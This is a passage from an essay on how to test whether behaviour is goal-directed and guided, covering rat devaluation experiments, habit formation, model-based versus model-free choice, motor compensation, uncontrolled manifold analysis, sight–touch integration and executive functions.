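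*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports the same problem within a single sequence of actions. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Straight after a sucrose session, eight of them received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. In the test the next day, the rats injected straight after the session did less of the second action than the other group, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again after the illness did less of the first action too. Robert Rescorla had found devaluation effects without a second tasting, so it may not always be necessary.

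Balleine and colleagues think that a Pavlovian process influences the action nearest the food: signals of food attract an animal whether or not its actions produce the food. If so, the drop in the second action is poor evidence of a belief about what that action does. A tester who looked only at the last step before the reward could wrongly conclude that the rat was acting on such a belief.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

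In contingency degradation, the experimenter changes what the action does while the food stays just as attractive. The food may start to arrive just as often without pressing. In a harsher version, the omission schedule, pressing delays or cancels food that would otherwise have come. An animal that presses because it believes pressing brings food should now stop.

Nelson describes an omission experiment that Dickinson and colleagues published in 1998. Rats were trained to press two levers for pellets, and some earned 120 pellets on each lever while others earned 360. The experimenters then added a sugar solution that arrived at random times, about every 30 seconds. Pressing one of the levers now delayed the sugar, though both levers still produced pellets. The rats with less training pressed less on the lever that delayed the sugar, whereas the rats with more training pressed both levers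 about equally.

Some animals never master an omission schedule, in which responding cancels the reward. Heyes and Dickinson present the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus meant food and so pecked at it. When pecking began to cancel the food, the bird gradually stopped. Food then followed the stimulus again, and the bird resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably go on believing that approaching food gets it food, since approaching still succeeds some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the timing doesn't fit this explanation. The pecking returned after trials in which the bird had *not* pecked and had been fed, so the success of holding back revived it.

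A contingency test alone is weaker evidence than a devaluation test. The animal can notice the change only if food keeps coming or conspicuously fails to come, so it can learn during the test. A habit that no longer produces food will also fade eventually.

### When an action becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, at one press per pellet. Nelson reports that giving the rats an aversion to the pellets reduced pressing in the 100-pellet group but made no difference in the 500-pellet group. When pressing earned pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls in both groups, which showed that the aversion had worked and that the 500-pellet rats had been pressing for a food they would have refused to eat.

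Another of Adams's experiments doesn't fit the obvious explanation that repetition turns an action into a habit. Two groups of rats pressed a lever equally often and earned equally many pellets, but one group also received several sessions of free pellets with no lever in the box. Only the group without the free pellets was sensitive to devaluation. Somehow, eating many unearned pellets made the rats' pressing more habitual.

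The reward schedule also affects whether devaluation reduces pressing. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, note that early attempts to show devaluation effects in rats all used interval schedules, and all failed. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched rats on the two kinds of schedule so that a press was equally likely to produce food. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio group.

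Perez and Dickinson propose that an animal learns what its action does from how the rate of reward varies with the rate of acting. If one press in ten delivers a pellet, a rat that goes from 20 to 40 presses a minute raises its reward from two pellets a minute to four. If a pellet becomes available every 30 seconds on average, the rat gets about two a minute at either speed, so pressing faster seems to achieve nothing. Long training has a similar effect, because a rat that always presses at the same rate has no variation to learn from.

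This would explain why Ruth Colwill and Rescorla found that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation despite long training. Their rats had several actions and rewards to switch between, which keeps the rates varying. Nelson's own experiments also support this explanation. When the schedule or the size of the reward changed late in training, rats that would otherwise have pressed from habit were sensitive to the value of the food. Other results are harder to explain this way. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions on a ratio schedule. Adams's 500-pellet rats were also rewarded according to how many times they pressed, but their pressing had become a habit.

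A rat that presses a lever from habit may still know that pressing it produces food. Nelson describes work by Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross, who trained rats until devaluing the food no longer affected their behaviour, then temporarily shut down part of the prefrontal cortex. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again. Their knowledge of the outcome had survived, but something had kept it from controlling what they did. So we can use a failed devaluation test to learn what is driving the behaviour now, but not whether the animal represents the goal.

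### The trouble with making habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have produced a habit in the laboratory. Participants learned from pictures on a screen when pressing a left or right key would earn M&Ms or Fritos. One group trained for a single session and the other for six sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they'd had enough of it, and went back to the keys, which no longer earned any snacks. The people with more training kept responding for the snack they no longer wanted.

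De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. Extra practice did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. They suspect that some of their methods may have hidden any habits people had formed, because devaluing an outcome by instruction may itself prompt people to think about outcomes.

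Later attempts also failed, including a preregistered one that four laboratories ran together. Some of the researchers suggested that most participants were already acting from habit after the short training, so more training could make no difference. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests instead that the devaluation hadn't worked. Experimenters can't force people to keep eating, and participants may be embarrassed to overeat or unsure what the task is for. A person who would still like another M&M and presses the key to get it is acting on a goal. When experimenters used money instead of food, the amount of training again made no difference. *Kicking the habit* (2018) adds that people in some earlier experiments knew more about the outcomes than the standard test had shown, and that this knowledge could have controlled their supposedly habitual responses.

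People may still have habits, but unchanged behaviour is weak evidence of a habit unless the tester has checked separately that the person no longer wants the outcome.

### Model-based and model-free choice

Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward, describes the difference more exactly. A model-based chooser has learned what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and it uses this knowledge to work out the value of an action when it has to choose. A model-free chooser keeps one number per action, a running record of how much reward that action has brought, and looks up that number when it has to choose.

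Suppose the left lever gives a sugar pellet half the time, the right lever gives a grain pellet 40% of the time, and each pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. Both choosers value the left lever at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the right lever at 0.4 × 10 = 4, so both prefer the left. Then, while the levers are out of reach, an illness lowers the value of the sugar pellet to −10.

| | Left lever (sugar) | Right lever (grain) | Prefers |
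|---|---|---|---|
| Either chooser, before the illness | 5 | 4 | left |
| Model-based, after | 0.5 × −10 = −5 | 4 | right |
| Model-free, after | 5 | 4 | left |

The model-free chooser hasn't pressed anything since the illness, so its record is out of date. Suppose that after each press it moves its record a tenth of the way toward the value of what it just received. If presses still deliver pellets during the test, one sickening pellet lowers its record for the left lever from 5 to 5 + 0.1 × (−10 − 5) = 3.5. The model-free chooser then switches to the right lever as well, and the tester can't tell the two choosers apart by which lever they prefer.

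Withholding the pellets only slows this down. Each unrewarded press lowers the recorded value by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5, then 4.05, then about 3.6, so the model-free chooser changes its choice after three presses. This is why the earliest presses in a test are the most informative, and why Adams and Dickinson needed control rats whose presses also earned no pellets.

The usual version of this description doesn't explain why some rats in the 1983 experiment passed the test and others failed. It makes the value of an action depend on how likely the action is to be rewarded, and that likelihood was the same for both groups. Perez and Dickinson proposed their theory of varying rates to explain the difference.

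### Does the word "goal" add anything?

Bernhard Hommel argues in *GOALIATH* (2022) that when scientists see purposeful behaviour, they posit a goal inside the animal and then use it to explain the behaviour, although the goal may be mainly in the observer's head. He likens them to the viewers in Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 experiment, who watched a film of moving geometric shapes and described characters with motives.

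He doesn't discard the notion altogether, because explaining three sets of findings requires something inside the agent. People represent the effects of an action before they perform it. For example, when a movement will bring up a picture of a face, brain areas that respond to faces become active beforehand. People also react when the result differs from what they expected, often pressing the right key immediately after a wrong one. And they act differently in the same surroundings, for instance when they are hungry.

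Hommel explains all three with what he calls event files, memories that tie a movement to its effects. At any moment a person has several criteria, and she acts on the file that best matches them. Someone who is hungry and wants company might hesitate between cooking and joining her friends at the cinema, and end up inviting the friends to dinner. Hommel doubts that there is a good way to count whether she had two goals that continued side by side or one that combined them.

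A devaluation test can't distinguish this account from the more traditional one. If "edible" or "pleasant" is among a rat's criteria, spoiling the pellets would presumably make the file for lever pressing match them less well, and the rat would press less. Hommel and Dickinson could therefore agree that the food's current value controls the pressing but disagree about whether any single thing in the rat's head deserves to be called a "goal". That disagreement matters less than it seems for judging a particular process, but it is a reason to devalue several outcomes one at a time and to expect more than one of them to matter.

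Overtrained habits are harder for Hommel to explain, because he rejects two separate routes to action. He can say that practice makes an action easier, and that ease is one of the criteria. But the rats that Adams gave extra free pellets had practised no more than the others, and devaluation still left their pressing unchanged.

### Guidance that the tests miss

Both tests concern why an agent performs an action at all, and we learn little from them about how the agent steers it. Nelson repeats a report from a diary study by the psychologist James Reason, in which a man on his way to get his car out passed through the back porch and put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket. Putting them on did nothing to get the car out, and a devaluation test would probably have classed it as habit. Yet getting his feet into the boots and his arms into the sleeves took a good deal of guidance.

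For a similar reason, the tests can't settle whether the skilled movements within an action are guided. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, observes that someone who intends to open a door does so through many small movements, such as bending the fingers and pulling, which adjust automatically and which the person doesn't separately intend. If Buehler's barista stops wanting the mug, the whole reach disappears, including the turn of his wrist. That shows the reach was for the sake of the mug, but not whether the wrist was being steered during the reach.

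Behaviour that has become smooth can still be driven by a goal. A pianist who no longer thinks about her fingers, for example, may still be playing for the sake of the music. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days, and on an overall measure both groups were equally sensitive to devaluation of the reward.

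The tests also require an action that the agent can repeat many times and an outcome that someone else can make less desirable, so they cannot be applied to much of what people do. Where they do apply, they compare behaviour before and after a change in what the agent wants or in what its action does. They do not show whether anything corrects a movement while it is under way. Testing for that kind of compensation requires interfering with the movement itself.

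## Testing for compensation, coordination and integration

A café owner could test Buehler's barista by tying a thread to the mug and pulling it ten centimetres to the left as he reaches for it. If his hand follows, something is compensating. She would also need to watch reaches in which the mug stays put, because hands wander a little anyway, and to pull at moments he can't predict. If he knew the mug was about to move, he could aim at its new place from the start, leaving nothing to correct.

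She should also sometimes pull the mug when he is reaching for the sugar. If his hand swerves toward the mug then too, it is responding to a moving object rather than to what he wants. This control matters more than the others because springs, reflexes and thermostats also counteract disturbances, but mostly in the same way whatever anyone wants.

### A driver who does nothing

If the owner never pulls the thread, she may see no compensation. The same is true of Frankfurt's contented driver, who coasts downhill without touching the controls. Carter calls this driver Al in a discussion of Frankfurt's account of action.

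If an identical car were on the next hill with its driver asleep, the two cars would follow the same course until one needed steering, and a recording of their motion wouldn't show which driver was guiding. If someone then rolled a barrel into each road, Al would steer round it and the sleeper would hit it. The barrel wouldn't give Al any control he lacked a moment earlier, which supports Frankfurt's view that Al's readiness to intervene was enough for him to be guiding the car.

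The barrel test can also give a false result, because the impact may wake the sleeper and he may then steer well. Anyone who watched only the rest of the descent would think he had been guiding the car from the top of the hill. A gentler disturbance is less likely to wake him. If the road tilts slightly to one side, Al will turn the wheel a little to compensate, while the sleeper will drift onto the verge.

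It is just as easy to mistake a lack of correction for a lack of guidance. Al may leave the wheel alone because he can see that the barrel will miss him. Or his steering may have failed, so that the car doesn't respond when he turns the wheel. On Frankfurt's view he is then no longer guiding the car, but he is still guiding his hands, and a tester who recorded only the car's path would not detect that.

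Di Nucci thinks philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories of action and start from the intuition that control identifies agency. A causal theorist could answer that Al's intention to get down the hill safely explains why he would swerve to avoid the barrel. Since both sides expect him to swerve, the example doesn't favor either view.

One successful swerve might be luck. According to the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, roughly, an agent has more control the more reliably it would bring about what it intends across a suitable range of circumstances. On this view the tester should vary the barrels, the bends and the weather and count how often Al stays on the road. Choosing the range is hard, because almost any driver would look helpless on sheet ice, and even the sleeper would look competent for a while on an empty straight road. *Skilled guidance*, a paper on how people and monkeys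 direct their attention, mentions Shepherd's suggestion that all action may require control over how it is carried out, and leaves the question open. Beginners are a reason for caution, since someone throwing darts for the first time may aim at the bullseye on every throw and hit it only once in fifty.

### A hand that corrects against instructions

Researchers in Lyon ran a test similar to the mug test, using a dot on a screen. People lifted a finger from a starting point and pointed quickly at a green dot about 22 centimetres above it. On one trial in five, the dot jumped to the left or right just as the finger set off, so nobody could plan for the jump. The researchers told six people to redirect the finger to the dot's new position and another six to stop moving as soon as the dot jumped.

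On 9% of the trials with a jump, the people told to stop touched the dot in its new place instead. They noticed the mistake and expressed strong frustration. These corrections came almost entirely in movements that lasted between about 200 and 300 milliseconds, whereas careless mistakes would have occurred at every speed. In both groups, corrections began to appear once a movement lasted 200 milliseconds, and the instructions made no difference in movements shorter than 240 milliseconds.

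The other group's results show that the people told to redirect would probably have made some of their corrections even without intending to. If only the people told to redirect had been tested, all their corrections would have seemed intentional. So a process can compensate for interference with a goal that the person no longer has.

The unwanted corrections probably occurred because people's intention to point had started a correcting process that they couldn't reliably stop for about a tenth of a second. They had set out to touch the green dot, which was the right thing to do on four trials in five, and a finger resting on the table presumably wouldn't have followed it. A tester can allow for such corrections by changing the person's goal as well as the target, and by treating slow corrections as better evidence of what the person is trying to do than fast corrections are.

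### Errors that do no harm

People leave many errors uncorrected, often for good reason. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argue that the best way to control a movement is to correct deviations from its average course only when they interfere with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort without helping the task, and it can add noise, because the random error in a muscle's output grows with the signal that drives it.

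To make this exact, they write v\*(x, t) for the cost a controller can expect to incur from time t onward if it starts in state x and does the best it can. The cost includes both failure at the task and effort. If the average movement passes through state x and today's movement is off by δ, the deviation changes the expected cost by

Δv\* = v\*(x + δ, t) − v\*(x, t)

A deviation δ is redundant, or harmless, if Δv\* is zero. Todorov and Jordan measure how strongly the controller corrects δ. They show that, for a broad class of systems, both this correction and Δv\* depend on the size of the deviation and on how steeply the cost changes at the new position. Where the cost is flat, the deviation is harmless and the best controller does not correct it.

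In one of their simulations, two points start 20 centimetres apart on a line and have to stop at the same place, anywhere on the line. Suppose the penalty at the end is the square of the gap between them. If the points are together and a disturbance shifts both by 4 centimetres in the same direction, the gap stays at zero and there is nothing to correct. If it shifts only one, the penalty is 16. In the simulation, the points always stopped close together, but where they stopped varied a good deal. When the task was instead to keep the midpoint at zero, the points could end up apart as long as they were on opposite sides of zero and equally far from it.

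The café owner should therefore push the barista's hand in more than one direction. If she nudges his elbow outward and he leaves it there while his hand continues to the mug, that isn't evidence against guidance. If he also quickly corrects a nudge to his hand, the two responses together are evidence that he is steering by the mug and not by a fixed path through the air. On Todorov and Jordan's analysis, the best controller magnifies deviations that make the task easier, so if she knocks his hand toward the mug, we shouldn't expect him to move it back, and he may even go along with the push.

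A marble in a level gutter also rolls back after a sideways push and does not return after a push along the gutter. But nobody can swap these responses by giving the marble a different task, the way Todorov and Jordan did with their points.

A process that corrects every deviation from a path can still be guided. Someone tracing a drawing has to correct every deviation from the line, because following the line is the goal. According to Todorov and Jordan, many older models treated all movement like this, with one stage planning a path and another following it. They argue that replacing the goal with a path generally gives worse results, since the controller spends effort on details that don't matter. A creature that worked this way would still be guiding its movements, but less efficiently.

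### A tug on the jaw

A tester can look for coordination by disturbing one part and watching the others. In 1984, Kelso and colleagues pulled down people's jaws without warning while they were speaking nonsense syllables. Scholz and Schöner (2014) call this study seminal in *Use of the Uncontrolled Manifold (UCM) Approach to Understand Motor Variability*. Speakers compensated differently depending on the sound they were about to make. The lips moved farther to close for a *b*, while the tongue adjusted for a *z*. Listeners to the recordings couldn't tell which syllables the tug had disturbed.

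Changing the syllable is the control, as changing the barista's order was in the mug example. If the upper lip had come down after every tug, whatever the syllable, the jaw might simply have been pulling it down through their physical connection.

The absence of a response needs a control too. A lip may fail to respond to a signal from the jaw because its muscles are idle at that moment. *Task-specific sensorimotor interactions in speech production* reports an experiment designed to rule this out. Six people said "apa" or "afa" while a device unexpectedly loaded the upper lip. Speakers use both lips for *p* but only the lower lip for *f*. Both lips responded to the load during "apa," and neither did during "afa." The lower lip is active in both sounds, so idle muscles can't easily explain why it responded only during "apa."

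Elastic tissue can produce a false positive in a test for compensation, because a stretched lip springs back whether or not any signal reaches it. Timing helps to distinguish recoil from a reflex. Recoil begins at once, while the fastest stretch reflexes take 20 to 50 milliseconds and slower ones 50 to 100. But even recoil can depend on the goal. Gomi, Honda and colleagues (2002) disturbed the jaw while people held either a sound that requires narrowed lips or an "ah", for which the lips are fairly relaxed, and attributed the lips' compensation to the regulation of muscle stiffness. A speaker who stiffens her lips in advance is a little like someone who wedges a door open on a windy day. The wedge holds the door when the gust comes, but she put it there for that purpose. Frankfurt requires an adjustment to have an explanation separate from that of the disturbance, and the stiffening seems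 to provide one.

### Two fingers and ten newtons

Researchers can't always disturb a system's parts, but their ordinary variation can also be informative. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein noticed that when blacksmiths struck a chisel, their arm joints seemed to vary more from blow to blow than the hammer's path did. Scholz and Schöner point out that he had no way to establish this, because joint angles are measured in radians and the hammer's position in metres, and there are more joints than directions in which the hammer can move.

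Uncontrolled manifold analysis examines only the parts and separates variation that changes the result from variation that doesn't. The uncontrolled manifold is the set of all combinations of the parts' states that give the same result. It is called "uncontrolled" because the system doesn't need to control which of those combinations it uses.

Scholz and Schöner's example is a rescuer pressing on an infant's chest with two fingers, who has to keep the total force steady. Suppose that in some simpler task two fingers must press with a total of 10 newtons. Here are four invented attempts, in newtons:

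| Attempt | Index finger | Middle finger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 10.1 |

Each finger averages 5 newtons, and on a given attempt the index and middle fingers depart from that average by a and b. The part of this departure that leaves the total unchanged is (a − b)/√2, and the part that changes it is (a + b)/√2. On the first attempt a is 1 and b is −0.9, so the two parts are about 1.34 and 0.07. Squaring each part and averaging over the four attempts gives a harmless variance of 1.205 and a harmful variance of 0.005. The harmful variance is so much smaller because, although each finger's force varies widely, the two fingers' errors nearly cancel.

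*Motor Synergies and Their Changes with Practice* (2023) contrasts this pattern with one in which, when the first finger presses too hard, the second is equally likely to press more or less than usual. The two variances would then be about equal. With more parts, the tester has to divide each variance by the number of directions it covers. If ten joint angles determine the position of a hand in three dimensions, seven directions are harmless and only three are harmful, so the harmless total would be larger even if the joints varied at random.

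#### Shuffling the attempts

A good control is to shuffle the attempts, pairing the index finger's force on one attempt with the middle finger's force on another chosen at random. This leaves each finger exactly as variable as before but destroys any relation between them. When the four attempts above are shuffled, both variances average 0.605, so the original difference between the variances came from how the fingers varied together.

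Shuffling matters most when the parts have unequal effects. Suppose the index finger presses through a lever that doubles its effect, and the two fingers' forces vary independently, with a variance of 0.1 for the index finger and 1 for the middle finger. The harmless variance is then 0.82 and the harmful variance is 0.28. They differ only because the noisier finger has less effect, but the difference could be mistaken for coordination. Shuffling the attempts would expose the mistake, because it would give the same two numbers on average. Scholz and Schöner recommend this kind of check for the same reason.

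Shuffling can't show whether the finger forces were matched at the start of an attempt or during it. A person might settle on 6 and 4 at the start of one attempt and on 4 and 6 at the start of the next, without either finger responding to the other afterwards. Abolins, Bernans and Latash (2025), in *Two sources of performance-stabilizing synergies*, separate these possibilities, attributing variation in finger forces partly to how people divide the total force and partly to adjustments based on sensory feedback. Both count as coordination, but only the adjustments also involve compensation.

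#### Seesaws, steady fingers and the choice of angles

The two ends of a seesaw would get a perfect score, because when one end goes up, the other goes down by the same amount and the sum of their heights stays the same. This happens because the plank is rigid, not because anything is being coordinated. A tester can distinguish fingers from a seesaw by changing the task, for example by asking for equal forces instead of a fixed total. A person's errors should then begin to rise and fall together, as in Todorov and Jordan's simulations, while the ends of the seesaw will still move in opposite directions.

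The measure can also miss coordination. Scholz and Schöner mention that a person could instead try to control each finger precisely. Someone who pressed with almost exactly 5 newtons each time would have tiny variances in both directions. If these were equal, she would appear to have no coordination, even though her total was very steady. It therefore helps to look at the size of the harmful variance as well as the ratio.

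Sternad and colleagues objected in 2010 that the result depends on how the researcher describes the parts. A researcher can describe an arm by the angle at each joint or by each segment's angle to the outside world. Moving the shoulder changes the forearm's angle to the floor even if the elbow stays still, so joints that vary independently can produce segments that vary together. Scholz and Schöner accept this but argue that there are physiological reasons to prefer joint angles. The body has receptors that respond to changes in joint angles, but no known receptors that directly signal a limb segment's orientation in space. This is a good answer for human arms, but it helps less with an animal whose senses nobody has studied.

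The same division also works for the response to a single disturbance. Scholz and colleagues had people stand on a platform that suddenly moved, then compared their posture just afterwards with their average posture on undisturbed trials. Most of the change across six joints was harmless, meaning it left the body's centre of mass where it had been. The farther the platform moved, the more the harmless change exceeded the harmful change.

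Variation that doesn't interfere with one goal may serve another. Scholz and Schöner describe a person carrying a nearly full glass of stout when a fly lands on his elbow. He can flick his elbow to get rid of the fly without moving the glass. If we knew only about the glass, we would dismiss the elbow's movement as variation with no purpose.

### Weighing sight against touch

A tester can check for integration by making two sources of information disagree slightly and seeing whether the person's response reflects both. As a control, the tester measures how well the person does with each source alone.

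Researchers at Berkeley did this with four people, who judged which of two ridges was taller by sight, by touch between finger and thumb, or by both. One ridge was always about 55 millimetres high, and the researchers worked out how large a difference people needed to judge reliably. By touch alone it was about 8.5% of the height. By sight alone it was about 4% when the picture was clear, and it rose to about 20% as the researchers added visual noise.

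If the errors in sight and touch are independent, the most precise estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (seen height) + (1 − w) × (felt height)

The weight on sight, w, depends on the variance of each source, and since variance is proportional to the square of the threshold T, it comes to

w = T²(touch) / (T²(sight) + T²(touch))

With a clear picture, w is 0.085² / (0.04² + 0.085²), or about 0.82. With the noisiest picture it is about 0.15. If the ridge looks 58 millimetres high and feels 52, a person who combines sight and touch this way should judge it about 56.9 millimetres high with the clear picture and about 52.9 with the noisiest. The observers' judgements shifted much as the formula predicted, and none of them noticed that sight and touch disagreed.

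An in-between answer isn't enough to show integration, because a person who went by sight on 82% of trials and by touch on the rest would give the same answer on average. But her threshold would be roughly 5%, making her less precise than someone who used sight alone, whereas combining the two sources should lower the threshold to about 3.6%. The observed thresholds were close to those predicted for combining, so the observers do seem to have used both sources at once.

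#### Combining without a goal

The formula weights sources only by their reliability and has no term for what the person wants. A weather station that averaged two thermometers and gave more weight to the more reliable one would follow the same formula, even though it doesn't use the temperature for anything.

A brain doesn't need to refer to a goal to get this result either. The Berkeley researchers suggested that some neurons respond most to one height and some to another. A clear view produces a sharp peak of activity around one height, while an unclear view spreads the activity out. If the brain multiplies the pattern from sight by the pattern from touch, the product peaks closer to the sharper of the two. The more reliable sense then gets more weight without the brain separately calculating reliability, and this could happen inside a perceptual system whatever the person was trying to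 do.

The experiment can't show that goals make no difference, since everyone in it had the same task. A better test would change the task so that combining sight and touch is a bad idea, for instance by telling people that the ridge's felt height is wrong and asking only how high it looks. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002) found in *Combining Sensory Information* that people fuse different cues within a single sense whether they want to or not, but that fusion between sight and touch isn't mandatory. Mandatory fusion is little evidence about guidance, but when people can keep the sources apart, it is worth asking whether they combine them to suit their task.

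*Skilled guidance* describes a similar contrast in the psychologist Michael Posner's work on attention. People stopped relying on arrows that often pointed to the wrong place, but they couldn't ignore misleading flashes, even when told to. Both kinds of signal affected where people attended, but they adjusted only their use of the arrows to suit the task.

#### Integration that doesn't show

A test may miss the contribution of one source when another is much more precise. If touch had a threshold five times as large as sight, the weight on sight would be 25/26, or about 0.96, and a tester would probably conclude that the person was ignoring touch. Blurring the picture would reveal the contribution of touch. A large disagreement between the sources can also hide integration, because the brain may discount a source that seems badly wrong. The Berkeley researchers kept the difference between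 the seen and felt heights to 11% or less, and suspected that a larger difference might have led people to disregard one of the senses.

A guided action may also need only one source of information. Someone feeling for a light switch in the dark can't see it, but that shouldn't count against her action being guided.

### When the marks come apart

A player piano coordinates its keys but gets no feedback from them, so it can't compensate for errors. The observers at Berkeley integrated sight and touch but didn't move anything toward a goal. A thermostat compensates for an open window, but it has only one thermometer and so has no separate sources of information to integrate. These cases are easy to recognise because each process entirely lacks at least one of the marks. Processes that show all three to a limited extent are harder to judge.

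In a second Lyon pointing experiment, for example, the screen showed a green dot and a red one, and people had to point at the green one. On some trials the two dots swapped colours as the finger started to move. This changed the green target's position just as a jump would, but people could tell only if they took account of colour. This time, people told to stop made no unwanted corrections. Those told to correct could do so, but only by moving more slowly.

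The fast corrections depended on location but not on colour, and people couldn't always suppress them. The slow corrections could also depend on colour, and people made them only when instructed to correct. A test for compensation alone would treat the two alike. The researchers could distinguish a narrow mechanism from something closer to the person's own steering by varying the information needed to correct the finger's movement.

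A 29-year-old woman who had had a stroke in the posterior parietal cortex on both sides of the brain had lost most of the fast corrections but could still make the slow ones. When she had to stop, she stopped as quickly as other people did and never followed the dot. The other participants said that redirecting a movement took less concentration than stopping it. She found stopping easier, because to change direction she first had to work out which way the dot had jumped. She is only one patient, but her results also fit the idea that the two kinds of correction have different sources.

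This suggests testing for all the marks together, in a task that the process can complete only by showing every one of them. The café owner could switch off the light as she pulls the thread, so the barista has to combine what he last saw with the sound of the mug scraping along the shelf. She could put the coffee machine in the way, so he has to lean before he can reach. On half the trials, she could ask for the sugar instead of the mug. A spring might explain why a hand returns to its course, and a reflex might explain why it follows a moving object, but neither would explain why the barista leans toward the sound when he wants the mug and ignores it when he wants the sugar.

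Since the marks depend on one another, they are stronger together mainly because different impostors fail on different marks.

They also don't show that anything is in charge. *Evidence for Coordinative Structures*, a set of notes on speech, describes the lips and jaw as self-organising: their cooperation arises from interactions among the parts, without an intelligent executive imposing it. That may well be how a speaker closes her lips after a tug on the jaw. It's harder to see how interactions between an arm and a torso could register that the order had changed to sugar.

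## How executive control produces the three marks

In Buehler's example, when a customer wants sugar instead of a mug, the barista stops listening for the mug, looks along a different shelf and leans a different way. This one change of goal alters what the barista attends to, what he keeps in mind and how he moves. Buehler thinks a single psychological system, the executive system, produces such changes in people. He argues for this only for shifts of visual attention, which psychologists understand unusually well, but he believes the argument extends to other kinds of action, possibly all of them.

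### The four executive functions

*Agential capacities* lists four executive functions, the operations by which the system regulates other systems:

- Switching activates the memories and abilities that a task requires, usually in place of those for the previous task.
- Maintenance puts relevant information into working memory, a short-term store with a small capacity, and keeps it active.
- Resource allocation uses a limited supply of processing resources to boost whatever helps the task.
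- Inhibition suppresses distractions and habitual responses that would interfere.

In *The Central Executive System*, Buehler illustrates the functions with someone adding 123,145 and 224,187 in her head on Hollywood Boulevard. She has to switch from whatever she was doing to the addition, keep the numbers and the carried 1s in mind, and resist reading the neon signs. If she is also talking to a friend, she has to divide her resources between the sum and the conversation. A task needn't involve all four. Adele Diamond's 2013 review of the field lists only three, because it doesn't separate boosting what is relevant from suppressing what isn't.

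The idea of a separate system for control came from patients with frontal lobe damage, some of whom do remarkably well on intelligence tests but can't manage their everyday lives. In *An integrative theory of prefrontal cortex function*, Miller and Cohen (2001) proposed that the front part of the frontal lobes controls the rest of the brain through sustained activity that represents a goal and the means of reaching it. This activity sends signals that bias the activity of other areas. Suppose the word "green" appears in red ink and you have to name the ink colour. Reading is so well practised that you'd normally say "green". On their theory, keeping the goal active strengthens the weaker pathway, from the colour to its name.

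Some of the evidence comes from interfering with the brain, not just recording from it. *The Central Executive System* reports that cats' brains responded more strongly to sensory stimulation when researchers cooled this area, as if something that normally damped those responses had stopped working. In monkeys, cooling it reduced activity in a distant visual area and made them worse at recalling what they had just seen.

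### What nine tasks have in common

It is hard to test whether the functions are distinct, because no task measures just one of them. A person who is slow to name ink colours may have weak inhibition, or may just be slow to speak. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, dealt with this by giving 137 college students three tasks for each of three functions. The three tasks for each function differed in most other respects, so whatever they shared was probably that function.

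In a test of shifting between tasks, students worked through lists of numbers, adding 3 to each, subtracting 3 from each, or alternating between the two. Alternating added an average of 15.5 seconds to their times. Tests of updating working memory had students do things such as keep track of the last few letters in a running series. The inhibition tasks included naming ink colours and looking away from a sudden flash.

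Scores on the nine tasks correlated weakly with one another, never above .34. Tasks that measure the same ability could still correlate this weakly. If two tasks each correlate at .5 with an ability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at only .5 × .5 = .25. When Miyake and colleagues estimated what each set of three tasks had in common, the three factors correlated at between .42 and .63. They concluded that the functions are related but distinct. Of the three factors, shifting best predicted performance on a test where people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and inhibition best predicted performance on a puzzle about moving disks between pegs.

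However, the evidence that updating and inhibition are distinct was thin. Miyake and colleagues tested each pair of functions by fixing their correlation at 1 and checking whether the model then fitted the data significantly worse. For updating and inhibition, misfit rose by 4.00, just above the 3.84 threshold for significance. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation ran from .30 to .96.

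Buehler's list doesn't quite match theirs. The study had no separate tasks for resource allocation, though the students did have to trace a maze and think of words at the same time, which presumably requires dividing resources. How well they did this was unrelated to any of the three functions, so allocation may be a further function, or this may have been a poor way to measure it. Miyake and colleagues also warn that shifting between tasks is different from moving visual attention between places, and may depend on different brain networks. A birder uses the switching function when she stops eating her sandwich and starts looking for a bird, but not when she looks from one branch to the next.

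### How attention gets to a place

Psychologists use the idea of a priority map to explain where attention goes. The map is a representation in the brain that is laid out like the visual scene and gives each location a value. Attention shifts to the location with the highest value. According to *Agential capacities*, two systems influence these values.

The stimulus-driven system raises the priority of things that stand out, such as a flash of light, and of things that matter in practice, such as a snake. It can shift attention within about 120 milliseconds, largely regardless of what the person wants. The goal-driven system takes about 300 milliseconds and raises the priority of whatever the person is looking for, or of a place she has decided to look at. Given enough time, people can choose where to look without being distracted by even the most conspicuous object.

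Buehler gives two reasons why we can't simply say that people guide the goal-driven shifts and merely undergo the others.

The stimulus-driven system affects searches that a person is plainly guiding. If she is looking for a green diamond among red ones, its colour makes it stand out and she finds it faster. If the green diamond is instead among green circles and one red diamond, the red diamond attracts her attention and slows her down. Her eyes may even curve toward it on the way to the target. Buehler says that something "draws" attention when it interferes with a search without taking it over. A loud bang behind her, by contrast, would capture her attention and disrupt the search.

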